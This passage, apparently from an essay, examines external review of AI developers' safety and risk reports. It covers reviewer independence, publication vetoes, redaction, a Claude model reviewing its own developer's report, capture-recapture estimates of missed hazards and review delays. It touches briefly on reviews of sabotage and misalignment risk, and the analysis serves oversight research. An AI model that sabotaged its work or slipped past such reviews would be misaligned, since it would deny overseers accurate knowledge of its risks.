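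The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. METR's separate estimate for October was about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The public wording was misleading because it made the company sound safely below the threshold when its own staff weren't sure. No template or search for defeaters would have shown this to an outsider. It became known because METR could compare the public report with the private one.

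### Who chose the reviewer?

Anthropic invited METR to do these reviews and decided what to show it. METR took no payment for the November work but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was also unpaid for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it let Anthropic edit the summary before approving the final text (METR, 2026). METR's 2025 review does not mention payment.

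METR works unpaid, which removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next report. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's reviews. It kept that right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short METR review published in October. Anthropic did not use its veto, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. In the spring, METR could also say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had not appeared.

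The November terms were better in that METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could tell readers when a redaction mattered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes METR as having "unprecedented access", including training data on unreleased models, forecasts and staff interviews. But the terms were worse in that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

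Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude, spend 24 minutes reviewing part of the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the result. Claude acknowledged its conflict of interest, found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A reviewer with an obvious stake can therefore find something useful, but its review is not independent.

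### Estimating the hazards nobody found

A reviewer who finds ten new hazards has shown that the authors' list was incomplete, but not how much is still missing. Two separate searches can provide an estimate. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 30, or half. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 25 hazards are about half of the total:

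30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Together the teams found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different hazards out of an estimated 50, so about 10 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard formula for its uncertainty gives a total between about 40 and 60.

Ecologists estimate how many fish there are by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories used the same method to estimate the total number of faults in a software design from the lists of several people who had inspected it separately. Later studies generally found that such estimates were too low, especially with few inspectors. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot, so inspectors tend to find the same easy ones.

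A shared template makes this problem worse, because it sends both teams to the same places. Consider again a system with 50 hazards, 20 of them in the template, where each team finds 90% of the hazards inside it and 40% of those outside. The average results are:

| | Inside the template | Outside it | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Hazards each team finds | 18 | 12 | 30 |
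| Hazards both teams find | 16.2 | 4.8 | 21 |
| Hazards at least one team finds | 19.8 | 19.2 | 39 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 30 | 43 |

The two teams have found 39 hazards and estimate a total of 43, so they think about 4 remain when 11 actually do. Without the template, two teams that each found 60% of the hazards would also have found 30 each, but with only 18 in common. Together they would have found 42, and their estimate of the total would be correct.

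The last row of the table also suggests a partial remedy, which is to estimate the hazards inside and outside the template separately. The two estimates then add up to 50. This works here because all the hazards outside the template are equally easy to find, which is rarely the case. No version of the method can count a hazard that neither team had any chance of noticing. If the teams divide the work, with one studying the software and the other the hardware, they will find few of the same hazards, and the estimate will be too high instead of too low.

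### Cost, access and delay

A serious review takes a modest amount of staff time for a large AI company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the November assessment for eleven weeks, or roughly six person-months, compared with four for the external review of DeepMind's case. A smaller review may be enough to test the reasoning in a document, but not to find what the document leaves out. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR made its most valuable discoveries, about training pressure in 2025 and the speed of research in 2026, by asking further questions or seeing further records. Access also helps only if reviewers use it. QinetiQ had access to BAE's reports on the Nimrod but signed off the work without reading them.

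Delay is a more serious drawback. The 2025 review took ten weeks, and the models were already in use. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR reviewed the sabotage report, and METR counted the lack of major incidents as evidence of safety. That evidence made its conclusion more reliable, but the conclusion came too late to affect the release. The November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks had before. A review before release would be more useful, but a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to resist one.

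Reviewers could use their time better by each listing hazards before they read the company's case. For its 2025 review, METR received the draft report at the start and the internal team's criticisms soon afterwards. This saved time, but it made any overlap between METR's concerns and the internal team's weak evidence about what both had missed. DeepMind's six reviewers wrote down their doubts separately, but only after a first reading of the same argument. Making separate lists before anyone opens the document would take about a day of a three-month review, and the overlap between the lists would give at least a rough idea of how many hazards they all missed.
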